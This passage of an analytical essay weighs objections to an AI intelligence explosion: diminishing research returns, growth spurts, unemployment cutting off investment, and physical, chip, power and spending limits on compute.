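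His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the things engineers improve. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

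Thorstad finds the philosophical arguments for an explosion too weak to overcome these doubts. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and so shows nothing about later rounds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance could be low just after engineers first copied a human brain in software, since they could quickly simplify the copy. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come fast, but sees no reason to think they would continue, and notes that Bostrom also expects diminishing returns to set in.

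The objections to Chalmers and Bostrom are fair, but the argument about performance is weaker because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now one such measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Cunningham and colleagues list it as one of the two common measures of AI capability, though they warn that both have flaws.

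Proponents mostly accept that improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson, in their analysis for the research organisation Forethought, weigh diminishing returns against the feedback loop in which better AI leads to more research, and Thorstad acknowledges that some earlier models of explosive growth already included diminishing returns. Critics such as Thorstad therefore need evidence that returns diminish too steeply for a growing artificial workforce to offset. A demand for extraordinary evidence is a good reason to reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it doesn't justify confidence that one won't. Somebody who puts the chance at one in five can accept almost everything Thorstad says.

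### Growth spurts and low ceilings

The bottleneck argument has become more precise since Thorstad wrote. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and show how this unevenness can produce a "growth spurt", an acceleration that stops by itself.

Their example is the training run with two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Because the compute costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two processes, A₁ and A₂:

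1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only the second process, whose share of the compute shrinks as it gets cheaper, so each further improvement helps less.

Suppose, for illustration, that the second process begins with 90 per cent of the compute and that the feedback is strong, with a direct effect of 0.4 and an effect through AI capability of 1.2. E would then be 1.6 if AI could improve everything equally.

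| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 123 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 129 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 108 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 70 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 36 |

Growth speeds up for about two doublings of the second process and then slows, and overall efficiency never exceeds ten times its starting level. Anyone who measured E during the first two doublings would have found it above one and might have concluded that an explosion was under way.

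Limits on how far a component can improve have a similar effect. A kernel is a small program that carries out a calculation on a chip. If it already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, its efficiency can at most double, however many AI systems work on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Kernels are also easy to check, so AI may make its fastest progress on some of the components with the least room for improvement.

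But this rules out an explosion only if the neglected process stays neglected. Once that process takes up most of the compute, improving it becomes the most valuable thing an AI company can do, and the spurt resumes if AI learns to help. Not all algorithms have low ceilings, either. Some have improved by orders of magnitude, and the 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 shows how much room for improvement there was in 2019. Even a temporary spurt might be large enough to matter. If AI could improve the processes that use 99.9 per cent of the compute, the gain could be up to a thousandfold.

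### Naam's argument

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam brought many of these points together in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He agrees that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman at some narrow tasks. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive figures about AI's work turn into much smaller gains in progress. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be several times stronger to sustain itself.

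Better AI might only maintain the pace of progress, which would explain how AI could do a large share of the research without any visible acceleration. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a precedent from chip-making. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, an exotic way of printing circuits with light, was a remarkable invention, but it kept Moore's law going a little longer rather than speeding it up.

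Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating, but later evidence has weakened this part of his case. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes two analyses from November that found an acceleration. METR's report on Anthropic attributes most of the speed-up there to AI, partly based on non-public data. The other analysis, by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who are themselves sceptical of an explosion, finds that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Moore's law shows that rising costs of this kind can occur with returns well above or well below one.

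Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

### When the researchers multiply too

People did the research in all the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, and training many more researchers takes decades. The research effort behind Moore's law grew by about 7 per cent a year, but an AI company could add researchers by copying software. In Thorstad's pond analogy, a larger fleet can catch more fish even as the fish become scarcer. If each catch pays for more boats, the daily catch can keep rising until the pond is nearly empty, though nobody knows how many fish, or improvements, there are to find.

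The lack of explosive growth in earlier fields is therefore weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems, because none of their products could take over the research. Evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find is still relevant, since that rate helps determine r. But we can't infer from history how fast research effort would grow once machines supplied it.

More researchers would bring a jump in speed even if r were below one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. AI can still improve a great deal even if the jump in speed then fades. Suppose automation makes progress ten times faster, so that efficiency doubles in 0.9 months instead of nine, and E is only 0.8. Each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. Progress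 returns to its old pace after 17 doublings, by which time efficiency has risen more than 100,000-fold. Those doublings take nearly five years, compared with almost 13 at the old pace.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would speed up research as much as people believe. If each doubling of the workforce makes research 41 per cent faster, a workforce a hundred times larger makes it only ten times faster. The agents would also need computing power to test their ideas, and with a fixed stock of chips each would get a hundredth as much as before.

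## The view that mass unemployment would end the investment

AI companies need money from customers or investors to buy more chips, and some critics expect automation to cut that money off. Workers are also customers, and people who lose their wages stop buying what machines produce. Even if AI could improve itself, it might then never get much further, because nobody would pay for the next round of improvements. These critics agree that workers would suffer, but they disagree about how the damage would reach investment in AI.

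### Ford's technology paradox

Martin Ford, who developed software and ran a technology business, wrote about automation during the recession of 2008–09. Ford (2009), in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, asks what would happen if machines could do the jobs of a large share of ordinary workers. Near the end of the book he applies his answer to technology itself. He calls the result the "technology paradox", by analogy with a time traveller who prevents his own birth:

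1. Truly intelligent machines, like other technologies of that order, will require trillions of dollars of investment.
2. In a market economy, investors will put up that money only if they expect strong consumer demand.
3. Automating routine jobs takes less advanced technology, so it will happen first.
4. If automation permanently removes huge numbers of jobs, and frightens the people who still have one, consumer demand will fall sharply.
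5. So technology "could essentially kill itself off", slowing or stopping before the most advanced machines arrive.

Ford attaches a condition to the whole argument. Technology kills itself off only if the economic system stays as it is.

Premise 4 rests on the fact that a market economy distributes purchasing power mainly through jobs. Ford supposes that machines take over perhaps 40 or 50 per cent of the jobs that average people do, such as driving trucks, selling insurance or keeping accounts. These people can't find other work, because the new jobs either need rare skills or are taken by machines too. Software that does one job well is enough for this to happen, so it doesn't require a machine with general intelligence. People who still have jobs then spend less because they fear losing them, and unemployment spreads even to jobs that no machine can do.

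Ford argues for premise 2 by going through the components of national output. Firms invest because they expect to sell to consumers later, exports are consumption in other countries, and governments buy services for individuals. "It all comes down to individual people buying stuff," he concludes. But shareholders are consumers too, so the premise holds only if their spending does not replace the spending that workers cut.

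Ford was right that advanced AI would need enormous investment. Premise 3 has held up less well, since AI solved famous mathematical problems before it could do a video editor's job, roughly the reverse of the order Ford expected. An intelligence explosion requires AI to take over AI research, which employs only thousands of people at the leading companies. If AI can do that research before it can do most routine jobs, demand will fall too late to prevent an explosion. Ford could reply that even a fully automated laboratory needs investors, who still have to believe that somebody will buy the product.

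Ford proposes keeping the market economy but changing how people get an income from it. He wants to recapture the wages that firms save through automation and pay them out through "virtual jobs", which would reward people for doing useful things. The main such activity would be education, because he fears that average people will stop studying once a degree no longer leads to a good job.

He is less confident that governments will act in time. Bill Clinton promised to reform American health care in 1993, and Congress was still debating it 16 years later, by which time the Internet had gone from obscurity to everyday use. The paradox therefore depends partly on a prediction that governments will respond too slowly. It also doesn't show that investment would stop permanently, since a government that restored people's incomes after a slump could restore investors' expectations as well.

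### Lower wages and less saving

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, also conclude that smart machines can undermine their own customer base, but in their model the damage comes through saving. In this overlapping-generations model, each person lives for two periods, working in the first and retired in the second. The young spend part of their wages and save the rest, while the old spend everything they have and leave nothing to their children. Firms get their capital, meaning machines and other equipment, from these savings, so each generation has to pay for the capital stock afresh out of its wages.

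Firms make goods by combining capital with computer code. High-tech workers write the code, or work in services alongside low-tech workers, who cannot write code. The stock of code follows a simple rule:

code now = δ × code in the last period + newly written code

Benzell and colleagues first set δ, the fraction of old code that is still useful, to zero, so programmers have to rewrite everything in each period. They then raise δ permanently to 0.7 to represent an invention such as the silicon chip.

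At first, code that lasts is worth more, so firms pay more for it. Wages jump by 16 per cent and national income rises by 13 per cent. But the old code piles up, and after six periods there is over 50 per cent more code than before the invention. Because 70 per cent of it survives from one period to the next, replacing the rest takes only about 45 per cent as many programmers as firms used to need (0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45). New programmers are in effect competing with code written by earlier ones, and many of them move into services, where the extra workers push down pay. In the long run everyone's wages are 44 per cent lower than before the invention.

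People with lower wages save less. They also put some of their savings into the rights to old code, which leaves less for machines. After six periods the capital stock has fallen by 65 per cent, while the stock of code is 1.5 times its starting level. If capital and code matter equally in making goods, output changes with the square root of their product, and √(0.35 × 1.5) is about 0.72. This matches the simulation, in which national income ends up 28 per cent below its starting level even though the technology has improved. Benzell and colleagues conclude that smart machines eventually harm the people who finance them.

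Nobody in this model is unemployed, and firms sell everything they make. The economy suffers because people save too little, whereas Ford argues that it would suffer because they spend too little. Frightened workers who saved more would therefore help the economy in Benzell and colleagues' model, but harm it according to Ford. In the simulation above, people save 20 per cent of what they earn. If they save 50 per cent, national income falls by only 10 per cent in the long run. If they save 95 per cent, it rises by 20 per cent and wages end up slightly higher than they began, but only after a depression.

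Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that in some versions of their model, small improvements in robots make later generations worse off, while large ones make them better off. An intelligence explosion would be a very large improvement. They also find that redistributing income between generations can ensure that all of them gain.

A simpler model, in Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda's *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, comes closer to Ford's conclusion that technology could stop its own progress. In this model, making investment in robots more productive can, after a generation, reduce what robots produce. Better robots lower the wages of the workers they compete with, so those workers save less, and less money is available to buy more robots.

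About a decade after *Robots Are Us*, Kotlikoff restated the case in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, with systems like ChatGPT in mind. He argues against a more comforting model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which only humans can invent new tasks, so there is always new work for them. The model also assumes that households live for ever and care about their descendants, so those who gain from automation pass on wealth to those who lose. Kotlikoff thinks AI already invents some things better than people do, and he sees hardly any evidence that people in rich countries look after the next generation in this way.

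An obvious difficulty is that the owners of AI may be too rich to spend all their wealth before they die. Kotlikoff answers that they would move it abroad for their children to spend over time, which would still leave their own country short of capital. He thinks the economy would normally settle at a permanently lower level of output, and expects a complete collapse only in extreme cases.

The decline is so slow that it is hard to turn into an objection to an intelligence explosion. Each period in the model is half an adult life, perhaps 30 years, and capital takes six periods to fall by 65 per cent. Proponents expect an explosion to take years or months, so it could be over before the first generation of savers retired. The model also leaves the economy with plenty of code but too little equipment. This shortage would weaken the economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips,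 but would do much less to stop a software-only explosion on chips that companies already own.

### Why firms would not hold back

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show in *The AI Layoff Trap* why sensible managers might not stop mass layoffs in time, even if they could all see that the layoffs would destroy the market that all firms depend on.

Their model has N identical firms in one industry, each deciding what share of its tasks to hand over to AI. For every automated task, a firm saves s, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. But the worker who did the task now has less to spend, so the industry as a whole loses sales of ℓ:

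ℓ = wage × share of income spent in the industry × share of lost income that nothing replaces

The firms divide the industry's sales equally, so a firm that automates one more task keeps all of s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a demand externality. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it.

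If the wage in the paper's example is $100 and AI does the same task for $30, the saving, s, is $70. Workers spend half their wages in the industry, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of the income they lose, so the industry's lost sales, ℓ, are $100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = $35. If there are ten firms, the one that automates the task saves $70 and loses $3.50 in sales. The other nine save nothing and lose $31.50 between them.

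Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and the cost of fitting AI into the next task rises steadily. If k measures how steeply it rises, then

share of tasks that each competing firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would give the firms the highest joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

When there are very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero. The two shares are then 70/k and 35/k, so competing firms automate at twice the rate that is best for them jointly. With k set at $100 for illustration, the model gives these results:

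| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in each firm's profit, as a percentage of its original wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

A monopolist automates the right amount from the owners' point of view, because it bears the whole loss of sales. In the bottom row, workers lose about half their income and the owners gain nothing, because lost sales and the cost of installing AI use up everything the firms save on wages.

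Firms would automate too much even if they foresaw the loss of demand, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm that held back alone would give up its own savings and still lose sales because of other firms' layoffs. A promise among firms to automate less would break down for the same reason. Better AI increases the excess automation, since each firm hopes to win customers from the others, but these gains cancel out when they all automate.

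Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would correct the problem. In the example, the tax would be about $35 per task when there are many firms. A basic income would support the people who lost their jobs, but it wouldn't change what a firm gains by automating one more task. By this reasoning, Ford's plan to recapture lost wages would restrain firms only if they had to pay more for each extra task they automated.

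The baseline model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, which maximises the loss of sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and still find too much automation. The model's more important limitation here is that it covers a single decision about AI that already exists. Nobody in the model pays to develop a better system, so it gives a reason to expect excessive layoffs but no direct reason to expect AI progress to stop.

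### The 2028 scenario

The idea reached a much wider public through "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay published on 22 February 2026 by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, an investment manager who suggested the subject. The main part, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028 and is labelled "a scenario, not a prediction".

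In the memo's scenario, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their October 2026 peak. The trouble begins when AI agents become good enough at writing software that companies can threaten to replace their suppliers' products with their own. The suppliers lose revenue, lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers also lay off staff and cancel the software licences those workers used. Each company behaves rationally, and the savings from one round of layoffs pay for the AI that makes the next round possible.

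In the memo's scenario, the layoffs fall mostly on well-paid office workers. The top 10 per cent of earners do more than half of American consumer spending, so a 2 per cent fall in office employment reduces non-essential spending by 3 or 4 per cent. At first these workers live on their savings, which hides the damage for two or three quarters. Then many of them take worse jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs too. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 driving for Uber. Output keeps growing for a while, but little of the money reaches households, and commentators in the scenario call this "Ghost GDP".

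The crisis then spreads to finance. Lenders had assumed that software companies would keep their subscribers and professionals would keep their salaries, and by 2028 investors are asking whether even the safest of America's $13 trillion in mortgages are sound. The government has to support more people while collecting less tax on wages. Unlike an ordinary recession, this one doesn't correct itself, because AI keeps getting better and cheaper.

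Investors took the essay seriously enough to sell shares. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market's fall that week may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Two days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that Shah was calling for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026).

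The scenario is useful mainly because it traces how money moves from one company to the next, which Ford's short argument doesn't do. It is weak evidence, since its figures for 2027 and 2028 are invented. It also fits poorly with doubts about an intelligence explosion, because AI continues to improve in the scenario while the economy breaks down. By 2028 the AI agents in the memo carry out research projects lasting many weeks, and Shah's companion essays belong to a series called the Intelligence Explosion.

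### What firms do when demand falls

Ford's paradox works only if falling demand makes investors stop paying for better AI. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, falling demand doesn't make firms automate less. A firm compares the saving on one more task with its own small share of the lost sales, and the result doesn't depend on how far the industry's total sales have already dropped.

Citrini Research explains how spending on AI could even rise during a slump. It imagines a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million, so its sales could fall by the same amount before it was worse off. In the scenario, chip makers therefore report record revenues and the largest technology companies keep building data centres during the recession.

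Distinguishing between buying AI and developing it resolves part of the disagreement. A company that buys an AI system to replace staff recovers the cost through a smaller payroll, perhaps within months, even if its sales don't grow. Developing much more advanced AI costs far more and pays off later, which is why Ford thought investors would need to expect a large market. But developers often sell to other companies, and as long as those companies keep shifting spending from wages to AI, the developers' revenue can grow while household spending shrinks.

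This source of money is limited. The company in the example has $70 million of payroll left, so replacing workers could raise its AI budget from $20 million to at most $90 million, and only if AI took over every job and the company spent all of that payroll on it. After that, the budget could grow only if sales grew or the owners put in more money. Ford's premise about consumer demand might then begin to matter, although whether investors would depend on workers' wages even then is a separate dispute.

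Ford himself saw that a slump could favour AI. His list of signs to watch for over the following 10 to 20 years included weak consumer spending that pushes investment towards labour-saving technologies, including robotics and AI. If he was right, the slump in premise 4 would at first increase the investment that, according to premise 2, it would end. The money would run short only later, when firms had little left to save on wages, and by then AI might already be doing its own research.

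## The view that chips, energy and money run out

Even if investors never lost faith in AI, they could buy only as many chips as factories can make and power stations can run. Some critics base this objection on physical limits that no invention can remove. Others base it on how long factories and power stations take to build, and on how much of its income the world will spend on them.

### What physics allows

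Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later a company that models computer memory on the brain, made the physical argument in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. He said that exponential growth consumes exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time, all of which are limited. He saw no reason why intelligent machines should be an exception, and concluded that there would be no singularity or runaway growth in intelligence. A machine that improved itself would reach the same limits on computing as human engineers, only a little sooner.

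Hawkins argued, correctly, that growth cannot go to infinity. But he also expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, and thought this "might happen quickly". Someone who uses "intelligence explosion" in the looser sense could accept nearly all of this, so the important question is how far away the limits are.

The physicist Rolf Landauer found one of them in 1961. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of a memory into one, which lowers the memory's entropy, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. The heat released is at least

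k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that went on sale in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and does roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 16-bit numbers. The brain runs on about 20 watts. The same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* roughly estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, assuming a quadrillion synapses that each handle ten signals a second.

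| | Energy per operation, in joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| B200 chip, one 16-bit calculation | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 150 million |
| Brain, one signal at a synapse | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 700,000 |
| Erasing one bit at room temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |

The rows don't compare like with like. An ordinary circuit may erase something like a thousand bits in the course of one 16-bit calculation, which would reduce the chip's room for improvement from 150 million-fold to about 150,000-fold. (Landauer's bound applies only to erasing, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use even less energy. Nobody has built a competitive one.)

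Today's kind of silicon chip will stop improving long before that. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that such chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than they were then. The engineer Omid Sardari describes an earlier limit in his blog essay *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*. He explains that smaller transistors used to run faster on less power, but around 2005 they became so small that current leaked through them even when they were switched off. Chip makers responded by putting more processors side by side.

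Sardari also contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the gigawatts that data centres use, and suspects that AI may be approaching fundamental limits. This is an odd conclusion to draw from the contrast, since the brain proves that physics allows human intelligence on 20 watts, and one gigawatt would be enough for 50 million brains. The comparison is also unfair because a data centre serves a great many people at once.

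There is a limit on speed too. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a computer can perform at most

2 × energy ÷ (π × ħ)

operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is some 10³⁵ times faster than a B200. Lloyd's computer would be a ball of plasma at about a billion degrees, so the number is useful mainly for showing that the speed limit is nowhere near.

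Hawkins still has a point, because exponential growth quickly uses up even enormous margins. If the 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's AI computing power all came from better energy efficiency, a 150,000-fold margin would last ten years. But an intelligence explosion, if otherwise possible, would need far less than ten years of such growth.

### Chips, memory and materials

Epoch AI's figure of 3.3-fold growth a year means that the stock of AI computing power doubles about every seven months and that about 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. Growth can continue at this rate only if factories produce far more each year than the year before. If production stayed at its present level, the stock would still grow, but much more slowly, growing 1.7-fold in the next year, 1.4-fold in the year after and 1.3-fold in the third.

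New chip factories take years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. It has built similar factories in Taiwan in about two years, which suggests that much of the American delay had little to do with the technology. Every such factory also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

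Memory is a separate constraint. A fast chip is of little use if it has to wait for data, and Sardari notes that moving data is often the bottleneck in running AI models. AI chips therefore carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies produce in quantity: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They can convert some existing production lines, but would then make less memory for phones and ordinary computers. Beyond that they need new factories, which again take years.

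Raw materials could cause longer delays, because a new mine commonly takes more than ten years to open. But chips contain only small quantities of most scarce materials, so the more immediate danger is that governments will restrict exports. China refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium, and since 2023 it has required licences to export gallium and germanium. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Governments can impose or lift such controls quickly. The controls change who gets the chips and may slow production, but they are unlikely to limit the whole world permanently.

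### Electricity

Data centres usually take one to three years to build. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI needed only 122 days to install a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in an old factory in Memphis. Supplying data centres with power is harder. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power plants that opened in 2023 typically did so about five years after their developers applied for a grid connection.

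The Memphis project avoided the queue by running gas turbines on the site, and other companies have copied the idea. This works only while turbines are available, and by 2025 their manufacturers had orders for several years ahead. A company in a hurry can pay more for electricity, since its chips cost far more than the power they use, but it still has to wait for turbines to be built.

So far these difficulties have not prevented very rapid building. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that 38 gigawatts of data centres will come online in 2027, roughly the output of 38 large nuclear reactors. Demand is growing even faster. Figures from the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026) show that capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026 amid record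 construction, but the share standing empty fell to 1.4 per cent. Customers are taking almost everything that developers can build, so data centres are currently in short supply.

### Opposition to data centres

Vincent lists local approval, along with power and fibre-optic cable, among the things developers now have to secure. Residents object to data centres' noise, their use of water and land, and their effect on electricity bills. Fortune (2026) reported in May that cancellations of American projects rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and that more than 20 other projects were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026.

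In the newest count, for the third quarter of 2026, the climate company Relae found that community opposition had stopped 16 data center projects, compared with seven in the same quarter of 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). The counts for the first and third quarters may use different definitions, so we shouldn't infer from them that cancellations have fallen.

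Relae valued the third-quarter cancellations at $64 billion, while Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts them at about $130 billion, half of its total for the year so far. Heatmap thinks even this is too low, since only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. It also finds that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

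A broader measure includes projects that opponents only delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 of these, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the same group counted 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. Delay can have very little effect. The town of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but builders started work a few weeks later, according to Fortune.

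One can't simply subtract the $260 billion in cancellations from the more than $800 billion that the largest American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026, though the comparison makes the cancellations look like a serious constraint. The cost of a big project is spread over several years, and a developer who fails in one county often builds in the next.

SemiAnalysis avoided this problem by checking projects one at a time. More than 300 local governments had declared moratoriums, in areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. That is about 6 per cent of the capacity due online in 2027. Most moratoriums did not cover the building site, came after the permit or would expire before construction was due to start. The audit leaves out a pause in Texas, so the true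 effect is probably larger.

It may also grow. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes state and local governments that now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one, and links to New York's announcement of the first statewide moratorium on very large new ones. Such rules would mainly affect the sites that companies need around 2030, because the buildings due in 2027 already have their permits. Money will also be a problem around 2030 if spending keeps growing as it has.

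### Running out of GDP

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so $800 billion is roughly 0.7 per cent of it. Suppose that spending on AI infrastructure doubles every year while world output grows by 5 per cent:

| Year | AI spending, in trillions of dollars | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.8 | 0.7% |
| 2027 | 1.6 | 1.3% |
| 2028 | 3.2 | 2.4% |
| 2029 | 6.4 | 4.6% |
| 2030 | 12.8 | 8.8% |
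| 2031 | 25.6 | 17% |
| 2032 | 51.2 | 32% |

Spending would pass 10 per cent of world output in 2031. A year later it would exceed everything the world currently invests in houses, roads, factories and machines, which is about a quarter of output. By 2034 it would exceed world output. The starting figure leaves out Chinese companies and many smaller ones, but if the true total were twice as large, each date would be only one year earlier.

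According to the "running out of GDP" argument, AI has improved quickly partly because companies keep multiplying what they spend on computing, which they could do because they started from almost nothing. Once AI spending reaches the largest share of the economy the world will tolerate, whether that is 3 per cent or 20, it can grow only as fast as the economy does.

The slowdown would be severe. If spending doubles every year and a dollar buys 35 per cent more computing each year, the compute that companies buy grows 2.7-fold a year. If spending grows by only 5 per cent a year, their compute purchases grow 1.4-fold a year and double about a third as often.

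The argument assumes that AI doesn't change how fast the economy grows. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and economic growth among the things that may restrict compute in future, but the economic loop might relieve the shortage. For AI spending to keep doubling every year at a constant share of world output, however, output would also have to double every year. Only an economy that AI had already transformed could grow that fast. The economic loop can therefore raise the limit on spending only if AI becomes enormously productive before spending reaches that limit, and if someone is willing to provide the money.

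If AI speeds up AI research enough before about 2031, the ceiling may not matter. If it doesn't, progress will slow when critics expect it to, and a later intelligence explosion would have to start from a much slower pace.

### Progress on less compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Compute also grew at a steady rate during those years, so it is hard to tell from the trend alone how fast AI would progress without that growth.

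Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. In the second, better algorithms come from experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and both are positive. A's growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute.

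A slowdown in compute therefore slows progress both directly and by slowing gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose λ/β is 1 and compute for both training and experiments triples every year. Algorithmic efficiency then also triples, for a combined ninefold gain. If compute instead grows 1.7-fold a year, which is half as many doublings, efficiency also grows 1.7-fold. The combined gain drops to threefold, and the time horizon grows at half its former rate.

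Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive.

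The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, but with the slowdown it would reach that point in 2033. For 80 per cent reliability on the same tasks, the delay is seven years, because harder milestones come later and more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If compute growth fell to a third of its earlier rate, as it would at the ceiling in the spending example, a time horizon that used to double every seven months would take about 20 months to double.

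The forecast dates are less informative than the length of the delays. The data end in 2025, before the acceleration that METR and others reported in November 2026, so the dates in both the fast and the slow forecast may be too late.

A more important reservation is that the second part of the model leaves out researchers. Progress depends only on experiments, so a million artificial researchers would achieve nothing unless they had more compute for experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, the formula becomes the growth equation with E = 1 − β, which is always below one. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, and that the model would stop applying if one began. Their forecast is good evidence that a shortage of compute would slow progress considerably if experiments are the bottleneck, but it isn't evidence that they are. That depends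 on whether better ideas can make up for missing chips.

### Limits that come too late

A shortage that begins in 2031 can't prevent an explosion that starts in 2028. This answers the objection from ultimate limits, which are orders of magnitude away, and it may answer the objection from money. Even during a shortage, companies can still use the chips they already have. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run millions of artificial researchers on the computing power it has now.

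But this reply depends on a forecast that the feedback loop will become strong enough by 2028, and nobody knows whether it will by then, or at all. If it needs another hundredfold increase in compute first, that would take about four years at 3.3-fold a year, and shortages of factories, power or money could delay the start much longer.

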